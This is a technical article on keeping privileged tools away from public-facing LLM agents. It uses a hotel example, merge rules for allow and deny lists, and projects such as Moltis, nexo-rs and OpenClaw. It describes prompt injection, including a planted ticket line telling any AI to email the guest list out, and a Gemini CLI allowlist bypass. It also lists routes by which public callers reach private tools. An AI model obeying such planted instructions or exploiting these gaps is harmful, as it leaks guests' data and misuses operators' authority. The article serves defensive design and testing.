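# Separate tool registries for public and privileged LLM agents, and how to test the separation

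## How an agent calls tools, and why a public one needs fewer

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program built around such a model that can also act, for example by searching a database, writing a file, sending an email or paying out a refund. It acts through tools, which are functions that the agent software runs on request. The software describes each tool to the model with a name, a short text and a schema, the formal list of arguments the function accepts. It keeps the tools in a table called the tool registry, which links each tool's name to its description and code.

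The same agent program often runs in both trusted and public contexts. In a trusted context, an authenticated owner or operator has started the run. In a public context, some input can come from a person the operator has not authorised, such as a website visitor or the sender of a webhook (an automatic message from another web service). A model that strangers can write to should not be able to reach tools that run shell commands, open files, send email or move money. One way to prevent this is to give public runs a separate, smaller registry. Some released software already does this. For example, *Tool Registry*, a documentation page for the agent program Moltis, describes separate "trusted" and "public" labels for tools.

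The number of tools available to agents is large and growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that outside servers use to offer tools to agents. The study counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that the share that take actions was rising.

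### A hotel with eleven tools

A hypothetical hotel runs two assistants from one program, which has eleven tools. The guest assistant answers anyone who opens the hotel's website. The operations assistant is for staff, who log in first.

| Tool | What it does | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| `search_rooms` | Lists free rooms and prices for given dates | Guests and staff |
| `get_policy` | Returns the hotel's rules on pets, cancellation and so on | Guests and staff |
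| `create_ticket` | Files a request for staff to deal with | Guests and staff |
| `read_ticket` | Opens a filed request | Staff only |
| `read_file` | Opens a file on the hotel's server | Staff only |
| `write_file` | Writes a file on the server | Staff only |
| `run_shell` | Runs a command on the server | Staff only |
| `send_email` | Sends mail from the hotel's address | Staff only |
| `refund_payment` | Returns money to a guest's card | Staff only |
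| `spawn_agent` | Starts a second agent with a task of its own | Staff only |
| `http_request` | Sends a request to any web address | Staff only |

Some of the private tools are riskier than they look. `read_ticket` only reads, but the tickets belong to other guests. `http_request` fetches or posts a page, and the request comes from the hotel's server, which may be able to reach machines that a visitor's browser cannot. The risk of `spawn_agent` depends on which tools the second agent gets.

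OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests offering a model fewer than twenty tools at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher with a small number. The hotel has only eleven, so its reason to trim the list is security, not accuracy.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a visitor asks for a double room for two nights from 14 March. The software sends the model her message and descriptions of the available tools. The tools described on a given turn are the visible set. OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, which carries the operator's instructions, so the model reads each tool's definition as text and never receives its code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema of a developer's tool and, later, the result.

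The model then returns a structured request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format with an identifier, the name of the tool (here `search_rooms`) and an input object (here the date, number of nights and room type). The request is only text, so no search takes place until the software runs the tool.

The requested call then goes to the dispatcher, the code that looks up the tool and runs it. The dispatcher finds `search_rooms` in the registry, passes the arguments to the matching function and gets back a list of free rooms. The software sends the model the whole conversation again with the list added, labelled with the request's identifier. The model can then answer the visitor or request another tool, and the cycle repeats until it stops requesting tools. OpenAI warns that one response may contain several calls, so the dispatcher must apply any check to each of them.

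"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. It requests a tool call, and the software executes it. Separate registries depend on this division, because the software can enforce a rule before it executes a call, whatever text the model has produced. A rule written into the prompt holds only as far as the model follows it.

The rule does have to exist, though, and the simplest dispatcher has none. The sample code in OpenAI's guide takes a tool name and arguments, runs one function for `get_weather` and another for `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. That is enough to teach how dispatch works, but the code doesn't take the caller's identity as an input. If the hotel copied the pattern with its own eleven tool names, the program would run `refund_payment` for a website visitor as well as for the night manager, even if the guest assistant had never received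 a description of that tool.

The effective set is the set of tools that the dispatcher will actually run in a given context. In the copied version, the guest assistant could have three tools in its visible set and eleven in its effective set. The name of a tool outside the visible set can still turn up in a request, because a visitor can type it or the model may know it from training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on the exact signatures of some common tools, including those for shell commands and file editing.

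When the dispatcher refuses a call, it can return the refusal as a result marked as an error, and the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Claude retries an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. That figure is for malformed calls, but it seems prudent to expect the same for forbidden ones and to apply the same rule to every attempt.

Web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search run on Anthropic's servers and never pass through the hotel's dispatcher. The operation has usually finished before the response reaches the hotel's application, so a check there would come too late. To withhold such a tool from the public, the hotel must not enable it in the request it sends to the provider.

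### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow instructions its operator would not want it to follow. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. For example, a visitor might tell the guest assistant that he is the duty manager and that it must refund his last stay at once.

In indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in data that the model reads later. Suppose a visitor asks the guest assistant to file a ticket about a broken lamp, and the ticket includes a sentence asking any AI that processes it to send the guest list to an outside email address. Filing the ticket is a permitted use of a public tool. The next morning, a receptionist asks the operations assistant to summarise the new tickets. `read_ticket` brings the sentence into the context of a model that also has `read_file` and `send_email`. The receptionist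 has made a reasonable request and may never see the sentence. Surapani and colleagues similarly observe that an email inbox is both something an agent reads and a source of hostile instructions.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider training the model to ignore such text valuable but rarely sufficient alone. One reason they give is that agents are useful because they follow instructions they find along the way. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track work on their code. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, as the user would have wanted. An attack differs from this in where the new text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing the source.

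They also argue that a check that correctly denies access 99% of the time is weak protection against someone who can search for the remaining 1%. Attack success rates vary by model and by attack, but the case for a separate registry assumes only that the rate is above zero and that nobody can prove otherwise.

### Whose authority the program uses

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which he called nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output,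 and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

The customer had no authority over the billing records, but he benefited from the compiler's. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that can be led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. The hotel's program is in the same position. It holds the login for the payment provider, the password for the mail server and the right to run commands, none of which a website visitor has. If the dispatcher runs `refund_payment` at the guest assistant's request, the payment provider receives a valid login and pays. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the human user.

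Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, since customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could not just check for the billing file's name either, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and the last version he wrote down needed fourteen logical operators. A hotel that let the guest assistant request all eleven tools and scanned the arguments for anything suspicious would risk the same growth in its rules.

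Hardy's remedy was the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. In Hardy's version, the compiler holds a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for his output file. The customer can't give the compiler a ticket for the billing file because he doesn't have one. Operating-system designers had described the mechanism by the mid-1960s. Each computation had a list of capabilities and referred to an object by its position in that list.

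Anyone can type `refund_payment`, so a tool's name can't serve as proof of permission to call it. The name can still safely serve as a lookup key if each context has its own list of tools. If the dispatcher looks up the guest assistant's requests in a table of three tools that doesn't include `refund_payment`, the lookup fails, and no further rule has to recognise the name as dangerous.

The same idea applies to a tool's arguments. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its example, a refund function takes no order number because the code supplies it. The advice is meant to reduce what the model has to do, but it also prevents the model from passing someone else's order number. At the hotel, the software could supply the visitor's session to `create_ticket`, so that no visitor could file a ticket in another guest's name.

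Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage an accident or error can do, but it also leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. The guest assistant needs only the three public tools to find rooms, answer questions about the rules and pass requests to staff.

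Christodorescu and colleagues caution that least privilege is hard to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change with the next message. This difficulty matters little for the guest assistant, because the hotel decided in advance what it is for. It applies fully to the operations assistant, which still has access to `run_shell` even when staff only want a summary of tickets. Separate registries address only the guest assistant's case.

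### What to assume about the model

In the threat model, meaning the statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, an attacker can make the public model request any tool name, with any arguments, any number of times. The attacker has no staff login and cannot alter the program or its configuration. The question is which of those requests the software will run.

This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most visitors want a room and a well-trained model will refuse many hostile requests. With it, the hotel doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour, which can change with every new version. It also makes the separation easier to test, because an engineer can send the dispatcher a made-up request for `refund_payment`, marked as coming from the public context, and check that no refund goes out.

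Under this assumption, the attacker has full use of all three public tools, so they need safeguards too. `get_policy` must not open an arbitrary file when given a file path instead of a topic, and `create_ticket` needs a limit on how many tickets one visitor can file.

A private tool can still run on an outsider's behalf by five routes:

1. By direct request, the public model returns the name `refund_payment`, and a dispatcher that looks it up among all eleven tools runs it.
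2. By an alias, meaning another name or route that leads to the same operation, the program blocks `send_email` but still accepts an older name for the function that sends the mail.
3. By a call that the model did not make, a visitor's browser sends a tool name and arguments straight to a web address where the program accepts them.
4. By a nested call, something that a permitted call has started, such as a second agent, a script or a scheduled job, goes on to call a private tool with the staff's set of tools.
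5. By injected data, a guest's text reaches the operations assistant through a ticket, and the trusted model itself requests a tool that it has every right to use.

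## Building a registry for public callers

The hotel can keep `refund_payment` away from website visitors in the prompt, the dispatcher or the registry, or by running the guest assistant as a separate process. *ADR 0004 — Per-agent tool sandboxing at registry build time* (2026), a design record for the agent program nexo-rs, compares the first three. One nexo-rs process can host several agents with very different powers. The record's examples include Ana, which answers sales leads on WhatsApp, and an operations agent that has the login for Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. Ana must never see or call the operations agent's tools.

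### Four places to separate tools

An instruction in the prompt takes the least work, but the nexo-rs developers rejected this option because it relies on the model to comply and fails under adversarial prompts. Anthropic likewise notes that prompt instructions don't change what Claude Code, its coding agent, allows.

Before running a tool, the dispatcher can check its name against the list for the current context, and so refuse `refund_payment` to a guest whatever led the model to request it. The nexo-rs developers consider this robust, but the model still receives descriptions of every tool and can request ones it may not use. Each such request wastes a turn, and a visitor might get the model to recite the descriptions of the staff's tools. The check also has to cover every path to the tools. If a programmer later writes a second function that runs tools and forgets the check, all eleven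 become available through it.

The third option is to build the guest assistant's registry without the private tools, which is the default in nexo-rs. Each agent's configuration has a list called `allowed_tools`, and the program removes every tool that doesn't match it before listing any for the model. This shortens the prompt and lets an operator see what an agent may do by reading one setting. But a mistake in the list can hide a tool that the agent needs. The agent then replies that it can't help, which puzzles the user and the developer, so nexo-rs has a status command that shows which tools each agent ends up with. The program also can't grant a tool mid-session.

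An empty `allowed_tools` list is more dangerous, because nexo-rs then gives the agent every registered tool. For a public agent, an empty list should mean no tools.

All three options leave the process itself with the same powers. In nexo-rs, the process that answers strangers on WhatsApp also hosts the agent with the Proxmox login, so a bug anywhere in it could expose that login. The fourth option gives the public agent its own process, with its own credentials, sandbox and network limits. If the dispatcher then wrongly accepts `refund_payment`, the process has no payment login to use. However, this option adds a second deployment to maintain.

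### Can a model call a tool it cannot see?

According to *ADR 0004*, one benefit of the reduced registry is that hostile prompts can't invoke missing tools, since "the model has no token string for them". Taken literally, this reason is wrong, because a model assembles its output from short pieces of text called tokens and can assemble `refund_payment` as easily as any other phrase.

The software itself, like a visitor or the training data, can give the model the name of a tool it hasn't been offered. Moltis' *Webhooks* shows the message that Moltis gives the model when a webhook arrives, which ends by mentioning a tool called `webhook_get_full_payload`. That tool isn't among the three that the page lists as open to webhook runs.

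The nexo-rs conclusion can still be true for another reason, if the dispatcher looks up requests in the same reduced table that the software used to build the model's list.

Let P be the public set, the tools that the hotel has approved for guests. Let V be the visible set and E the effective set of a public run. The separation holds when

E ⊆ P

which means that every tool the dispatcher will run is one the hotel has approved. V doesn't appear in the condition at all. The hotel's options compare as follows:

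| Set-up for the guest assistant | Visible set V | Effective set E | E ⊆ P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the private tools from the model only | 3 public tools | All 11 tools | No |
| Show every tool and check each call | All 11 tools | 3 public tools | Yes |
| Use one reduced table for both | 3 public tools | 3 public tools | Yes |
| Show only a search tool at first | The search tool | The search tool and 3 public tools | Yes, if the hotel has approved the search tool |

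A nexo-rs agent can have several inbound bindings, which connect it to different channels and can give each channel a different selection of tools. For such an agent, the base registry keeps every tool, and the program filters it on each turn. The full registry is therefore in memory during a public turn, and the separation depends on the dispatcher using the filtered version. An engineer can test this by sending the dispatcher a request, marked as coming from the public channel, for a tool that only the private channel allows.

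Cairnloop, a library for the Elixir programming language, explicitly keeps the two sets apart. It describes its function for listing available tools as an advisory filter that hides tools from the interface. A separate validation function makes the authoritative decision.

Permissions can also change after the model has read a tool's description. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context. If a user adds the rule mid-session, Claude can't call the tool, starting with its next tool call. Removing the definition alone would not prevent the call, because Claude may have read the definition several turns earlier.

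### A configured limit that the program ignored

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent, which programmers also run in automated jobs on GitHub, for example to sort issues that strangers have filed. In April 2026, Google published a security advisory for it, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces in a public vulnerability database. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-12537.

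In earlier versions, an operator could use an allowlist to limit the agent's shell tool to `echo`, a command that prints text. But in `--yolo` mode, which skips approval requests, the program ignored the allowlist and would run any command. A stranger could therefore write an issue with instructions that led the agent to run commands they chose.

Comparing tool names would not have revealed the problem, because the shell tool was on the allowlist. When a rule limits a tool's arguments, P and E have to be sets of permitted operations. In this case, P contained `echo`, while E contained every command the shell would accept.

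Version 0.39.1 applies the allowlist in `--yolo` mode too. Google warned that some workflows that depended on the old behaviour might fail silently after the update. A test in the ordinary mode alone would probably have missed the original defect. A better test would allow only `echo`, request both `echo` and a different harmless command in every mode, and check that only `echo` runs.

The advisory's severity score of 10.0, the maximum, also covers a second defect. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. If the folder came from a stranger's pull request (a proposed change to the code), the stranger could supply environment variables that led to code execution. The usual assumption that an attacker can't alter the configuration fails if the program reads its configuration from the attacker's files. Gemini CLI now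 requires someone to mark the folder as trusted first.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, one of the two researchers Google credited, demonstrated his attack against the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for untrusted input. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and says the vulnerabilities are in the software around the model. He recommends checking trust again at the point of use, since an earlier decision may no longer hold by then. In a dispatcher, this means running the final check immediately before the function runs, after every mode and override has taken effect.

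### How Moltis builds the public copy

Moltis labels each tool in its registry with a source and an audience. The source can be built-in, an MCP server or a WASM component (a small program in the portable WebAssembly format). The audience can be trusted or public. Moltis used to recognise MCP tools by a name prefix, but it now filters by the source label, so a tool's name no longer affects the result.

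A built-in tool is trusted by default. To make it public, a developer must review it and register it with a different function, `register_public`. If someone added a twelfth tool to the hotel's program without thinking about guests, guests would not get it. MCP and WASM tools are always registered as trusted, and nothing in a third party's description or metadata can change that.

Suppose the hotel connects an MCP server that has its own `get_policy` tool. If the new tool overwrote the old entry, guests might run a third party's code under an approved name, so Moltis rejects duplicate names. A developer may still want to wrap a tool in extra code, for example to log every call. The `replace` function allows this and keeps the original source and audience, so a wrapper around `refund_payment` stays trusted. A wrapper around a public tool stays public, so the developer should review the new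 code as carefully as the old.

For a public run, Moltis copies the registry and keeps only the public tools. It does this before it builds the schemas for the model. For the condition E ⊆ P to hold, the dispatcher must also use this copy to run calls.

A public label makes a tool eligible for public use, but a public run may still have no tools. Webhook runs have none unless their configuration opts in, and even then they can use only `calc`, `web_search` and `web_fetch`. A rule that allows `*`, meaning every tool, can't add others. A webhook with no tool policy gets no tools, but an empty policy permits all the public tools, and a policy with only a deny list permits all except those it denies. Moltis therefore recommends a short, non-empty list of allowed tools.

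According to Moltis' *Security Architecture*, the public `web_fetch` tool itself looks up the address behind a web link and blocks private network ranges, so an outsider can't use it to reach internal machines.

Moltis gives guests on messaging services no tools by default. It applies both the public ceiling and a rule that denies every tool name, so an ordinary allow rule can't restore any. An operator can lift these limits with two account settings described in Moltis' *Tool Policy*. Setting `untrusted_audience` to `"trusted"` makes MCP and other trusted tools eligible, and setting `untrusted_tools` to `"policy"` removes the blanket denial. With both changes, guests can receive MCP tools even though the registry still labels those tools trusted.

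The settings cover every guest and shared chat on the account. Outsiders get every tool that other rules allow, so their access is broad unless those rules are restrictive. Moltis' documentation is inconsistent about which services support these settings. *Tool Policy* lists Telegram and Slack, while *Channels* lists Slack and WhatsApp. Anyone auditing a Moltis installation should search for both settings and test which tools a guest receives.

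### Searching for tools on demand

According to Moltis, describing every tool on every turn takes up more than 15,000 tokens of the model's context per turn when many MCP servers are connected. Moltis's lazy mode avoids this by first showing the model only one tool, `tool_search`. A keyword search returns up to 15 tool names with descriptions. When the model searches for an exact name, Moltis returns the full schema and activates the tool, which the model can call on its next step.

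Searching by exact name carries the greater risk because it activates a tool. If the guest assistant's search read the full registry, a visitor could have the model look up `run_shell`, activate it and then call it. Both kinds of search must therefore read the filtered copy, and the dispatcher must do the same when the call arrives. In *Tool discovery & filtering*, a guide to an agent component called ReactPlanner, filtering decides which tools exist for a request before the model can search among them and activate one.

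In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, *Tool Search* limits searching, describing and calling to the tools granted to the session, "not the whole process registry". Hermes rebuilds the search catalogue whenever it assembles the model's list of tools, so the catalogue stays current when the tools change. If the model calls a hidden tool by its real name, Hermes puts the call through the usual checks and runs it. The effective set is deliberately larger than the visible set, which is safe because both contain only tools that the session may use.

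MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' applications, also avoids stored lists. When a caller asks to list, search or invoke tools, MuleSoft's gateway resolves the request against that caller's current set of tools.

Hermes can also search connectors, which are tools on a remote gateway that Nous Research manages. Connectors never enter the local registry, so filtering that registry can't remove them. An operator building a public agent on Hermes should turn connectors off or test separately which ones a public session can reach.

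Nous Research also found in benchmarks that when the GitHub tool was hidden, some models ran GitHub's command-line program in the terminal instead of searching for the tool. Hiding a specific tool does little if a more general one can produce the same effect.

### A public agent beside an unrestricted one

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging services. Its central process, the gateway, can host several agents. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* includes an example with two agents, `main` and `public`. The `main` agent runs without a sandbox or tool restrictions. The `public` agent always runs in its own container, has a separate workspace folder and may use only the `read` tool.

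The configuration also denies `public` four tools for running commands and changing files. The allowlist already excludes them, but the denials would still apply if someone later widened it. If an allowlist leaves an agent with no usable tools, OpenClaw stops before it sends the prompt to the model, so the operator notices the mistake. In nexo-rs, an empty list gives the agent full access.

The example leaves out the bindings that decide which agent receives a message. Another example on the same page sends one WhatsApp group to a restricted family agent and all other WhatsApp messages to an unrestricted `main` agent. If the owner adds the assistant to a second group and forgets to write a binding for it, that group's messages go to the unrestricted agent. A hotel should instead send any unmatched message to the guest assistant.

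OpenClaw's maintainers don't offer this arrangement as protection against hostile users. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Users who may be hostile need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. OpenClaw's security guidance also calls for separate credentials.

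By default, any agent that has tools and runs without a sandbox can read and search every other agent's conversations on the same gateway, and can send messages to them. A sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those it started, but unsandboxed agents with tools can still read its transcripts. In the two-agent example, `main` can therefore read whatever a stranger has written to `public`. Operators who know about this access can restrict it.

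A shared configuration is another weakness. OpenClaw has an owner-only tool that lets a model change the gateway's settings, and its developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, new settings appeared faster than the developers extended the list. A manipulated model with this tool could save unsafe changes, including some that affected command execution and credential forwarding. The `public` agent in the example would not have had the tool, but when agents share a process and its configuration, one that can change the configuration may be able to weaken the limits on the others.

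Separate registries inside one process restrict what each model can get the dispatcher to run, but they rely on the rest of that process being free of serious bugs. OpenClaw's maintainers don't promise this to people with hostile users, and they close reports that assume mutually hostile users on one shared host. If a hotel ran both assistants on one gateway and a guest reached the privileged assistant's tools, the maintainers might not treat it as a vulnerability.

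### Giving the public agent its own process

For the hotel, the stronger design runs the guest assistant as a separate process under its own operating-system account. Its database login can read room availability and add tickets, but can't read tickets. The process has a copy of the hotel's rules but no payment login or mail password. If a faulty dispatcher let a `refund_payment` request through, the payment provider would still refuse it because the process has no valid login. This applies Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy to a whole process.

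Credentials can reach a process in ways its operator didn't intend. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a proposal to supply an agent's cloud credentials through a socket, a connection point that the operator attaches to the agent's container. A container without the socket has no credentials. The proposal favours this over environment variables, which leak to every process, and over sharing the credentials folder. If an agent has that folder, a shell command can read the credentials file directly even when the agent's deny list forbids it.

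Willison (2026) describes a sandbox in which a proxy makes authenticated calls without giving the agent the secret. This protects the secret from theft, but the agent can still use the secret's authority through the proxy. A proxy for guests must therefore block refunds as strictly as the dispatcher does.

The sandbox limits what the process can do if an attacker gets it to run a command. Anthropic cautions that a Claude Code rule for Bash, its shell tool, matches the text of a command and can miss the same program invoked in a different form. It recommends a sandbox for file and network limits that don't depend on the text. Moltis runs commands in containers with no network access by default. An operator can allow chosen domains through a proxy, which logs each request, including those it refuses. The hotel's guest process needs to connect only to the model provider and the booking database.

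Shared folders can undo some of this separation. Moltis keeps uploaded files in one directory tree, which is readable inside sandboxes by default. Any agent session can read the tree if its tools and sandbox permit. The documentation advises against uploading health information or other private data unless every session with that access is allowed to see it. A setting removes the tree from local containers, but tools that run outside them need their own restrictions.

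### Deciding who is calling

None of these measures helps if the program gives a stranger the staff's registry, so the program has to choose the registry based on an identity that the sender can't edit. A visitor to the hotel's website can claim to be the duty manager, change his display name or add a `role` field to his browser's request, but he can't forge a login session that the hotel's server has verified. The server should set the context from that session before the model reads the message, and no output from the model should be able to change it.

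Moltis keeps separate lists of the people who may chat and the operators who may use privileged functions. It recognises an operator only by the exact identifier that the messaging service assigns to the sender, so a username, partial identifier or wildcard pattern does not match. If the operator list is empty, nobody is an operator, not even the owner. Earlier versions used the chat list for both purposes, so anyone allowed to message the assistant could also run shell commands and approve pending ones.

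The default role for new senders still deserves care, because Moltis preselects the operator role when someone approves a new sender on an account that has no operators. The developers assume that the first person to ask is almost certainly the owner, which is a reasonable assumption for a personal assistant but a less reasonable one for a hotel's agent.

OpenClaw has made similar changes. According to its release notes, privileged commands now require explicit owner authority, and admission to a Discord voice conversation is separate from the owner's authority. But an empty channel allowlist, or one containing `*`, can leave commands effectively open to everyone on that channel, according to OpenClaw's page on command authorisation.

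Phone numbers and network addresses don't reliably identify an operator. A caller can fake the phone number that a telephone network displays, so Moltis never accepts one as proof that the caller is an operator. Many websites sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives public traffic and passes it on. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the program, every visitor appears to be local, and a program might treat any local connection as the owner's. Moltis checks for signs of forwarding, and it has a setting that treats all connections as remote for proxies that leave no such signs.

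An authentic webhook can still contain text written by a stranger. GitHub signs its messages, so Moltis can verify that a notice of a new pull request came from GitHub. But anyone with a GitHub account may have written the title and description, and Moltis treats the contents as untrusted. OpenClaw's *Configuration — hooks* gives similar advice about the secret token in its own webhooks, which lets a message in but doesn't authenticate the sender. OpenClaw's session keys select a conversation but don't authenticate anyone either, so knowing a key doesn't prove a right to that conversation.

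Earlier messages in a conversation matter as well as the current sender. Moltis treats every ordinary turn in a group chat as untrusted, even when an operator writes it, because the model also reads what other people wrote there. If Moltis can't determine the chat type, it assumes the chat is shared. It currently applies the same restrictions to Discord, Microsoft Teams and Matrix, even for direct messages. Moltis also leaves the owner's profile and long-term memory out of untrusted turns.

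OpenClaw, by contrast, puts all direct messages into one session by default so an owner can move between devices. The OpenClaw access guide advises separate sessions when more than one person can write to the assistant. The hotel faces the same problem when a receptionist takes over a guest's chat. If her login switched that conversation to the staff registry, the guest's earlier messages would be in the context of a model that can issue refunds. She should open a new staff session and leave the guest's conversation with its three public tools.

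## Combining allow and deny rules without reopening access

One list of three tools would be enough for the hotel's guest assistant, but most agent software combines rules from several places. A company may want to ban administrator commands on every agent its staff run, so Docker lets users set global permissions that apply whichever agent configuration they load. An operator may also trust one model provider less than another. Moltis gives the example of denying `exec`, its shell tool, only while OpenAI is the active provider. Other rules apply to one chat channel, one sender, or sandboxed sessions.

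Moltis reads six layers in order: global, model provider, agent, channel, sender and sandbox. A session in the web interface has no channel or sender layer. The agent layer covers only sub-agents, so a strict agent policy doesn't restrict the main agent.

OpenClaw applies up to eight filters. It starts with a profile, which is a ready-made allow list, and a second profile for the model provider. It then applies the global lists, the provider's lists, the agent's lists, the agent's lists for that provider, and finally the lists for sandboxes and sub-agents.

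A profile's name doesn't reliably indicate its risk. In Moltis, the `minimal` profile contains only the `exec` tool. In OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*, `minimal` contains a status tool and the `gateway` tool's maintenance actions, which can update or restart the program at the owner's request.

### Two merge rules

Each layer can have an allow list and a deny list, and the program has to combine them into one effective set. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the allow lists in order and D₁ to Dₙ the deny lists. Let C be the ceiling that no allow rule can exceed, such as Moltis' audience limit. The sign ∖ means "without".

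In Moltis, deny lists accumulate, but a later allow list replaces an earlier one unless the later list is empty:

E = (C ∩ A_last) ∖ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

Here A_last is the last allow list with anything in it. If every allow list is empty, A_last is the full set of tools.

In OpenClaw, a tool has to pass every layer:

E = (C ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∖ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

A layer with no allow list counts as the full set, and so does C if the operator hasn't set a ceiling. Both programs handle denials the same way and differ only in how they treat a tool that an earlier allow list left out.

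### The same three layers under each rule

Suppose three layers apply to a guest's message. The global layer denies `run_shell`. The channel layer for the website allows `search_rooms` and `get_policy`. The sender layer allows `*`, perhaps because someone meant to exempt a colleague but wrote a rule that matches every visitor. If there is a ceiling, it is the hotel's public set of three tools.

| Merge rule | Allow lists after merging | Effective set |
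|---|---|---|
| Replacement, no ceiling | All 11 tools | 10 tools: everything except `run_shell` |
| Replacement, public ceiling | All 11 tools, cut to 3 by the ceiling | 3 tools: `search_rooms`, `get_policy`, `create_ticket` |
| Intersection | 2 tools | 2 tools: `search_rooms`, `get_policy` |

In the first row, the guest can reach `refund_payment`, `send_email` and `read_file` because the sender layer discarded the channel's allow list, which had kept these private tools out. The global denial still blocks `run_shell`, so an engineer who checked only that tool might conclude that the rules worked.

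The ceiling in the second row keeps all the private tools away from the guest. She still gains `create_ticket`, which is approved for guests in general but had been left out of the channel layer. If the hotel had turned off tickets on the website because of spam, the sender rule would have turned them back on.

Some software discards the denials too. In Calute, a Python library for agents, an agent's own policy replaces the global policy. In an example from its documentation, the global policy denies `execute_shell`, but an agent called `coder` can still run it because its own policy allows the tool. If the hotel's sender layer worked this way, the guest would have all 11 tools.

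The order of the layers matters only if a later allow list replaces an earlier one instead of intersecting with it. Moltis applies the sandbox layer last, and its documentation includes an example where that layer allows only `exec`. Suppose an operator has limited a colleague to `web_search` in direct chats, and the colleague's session runs in a sandbox. By the stated merge rule, the sandbox list replaces the colleague's list, so he loses the search tool and gains a shell. A guest under the default ceiling would still get no tools.

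### Adding a layer should never add a tool

The hotel should require that a new layer can remove tools from the effective set but never enlarge it:

E(L₁, …, Lₙ, Lₙ₊₁) ⊆ E(L₁, …, Lₙ)

Intersection has this property because neither intersecting a set with another list nor subtracting a deny list from it can add anything to it. Replacement doesn't, as the example shows: the first two layers leave two tools, and the third raises the number to ten.

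tkach, a library for building agents in the Rust programming language, calls its version of the property "deny-monotonic". It combines a parent's policy with a child's by requiring both to allow a tool. In one of its tests the parent allows `read` and `write`, the child allows `read` and `grep`, and only `read` survives. The developers contrast this with the coding agent opencode, which by their account uses the last matching rule, so that a later permission can silently override an earlier denial. They concede that opencode's approach is more convenient for users. zeptoclaw, another Rust program, has five filters, each of which can veto a tool.

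Moltis meets part of the requirement because no later layer can restore a tool that an earlier layer denied by name. An operator could therefore put every important restriction in a deny list, but the list would not cover a new tool until someone added it.

Named rules and priorities make it harder to guarantee that a denial holds. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification, arranges policies in a tree of folders and doesn't let a child folder replace a parent's deny rule, which it calls a security invariant. Yet a child policy can set `inherit: false`, which excludes every policy above it, including denials. A child can also add a rule under a new name. The engine sorts the merged rules by priority and follows the first match, so a new rule that allows `refund_payment` at a higher priority would override the parent's denial, even though the denial is still in the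 list.

The draft also defines when one policy is "stricter than" another. The comparison covers limits on tokens, calls and time, the number of blocked patterns and a few other settings, but not the list of allowed tools. A policy that permits every tool can therefore count as stricter than one that permits two, if its token limit is lower and the other settings are equal. An operator comparing two policies should compute both effective tool sets and check whether one contains the other.

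If the ceiling C is the hotel's public set P, then E ⊆ P under either merge rule, however badly someone writes the layers. Intersection alone protects the private tools only if at least one sufficiently restrictive layer applies to the run. If nobody has written a layer for a new messaging channel, there is nothing to intersect. The hotel needs the ceiling to protect the private tools and intersection to stop other layers from undoing its narrower restrictions.

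OpenClaw has an optional setting, `gatewayPolicy`, that limits a gateway to a list of tools and applies after all the ordinary permissions. The list must name individual tools, because OpenClaw rejects wildcards and groups. The check runs after hooks (extra code that can alter a request) and after OpenClaw prepares approvals, so it still blocks a permitted request that a hook has turned into a forbidden one. The limit also covers conversations that the owner starts. If the hotel's guests and staff shared a gateway, limiting it to three tools would take the other eight away from staff, which is another reason to give guests their own gateway. `gatewayPolicy` doesn't restrict the native tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so an operator who runs Codex through OpenClaw has to limit those separately.

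### What intersection costs

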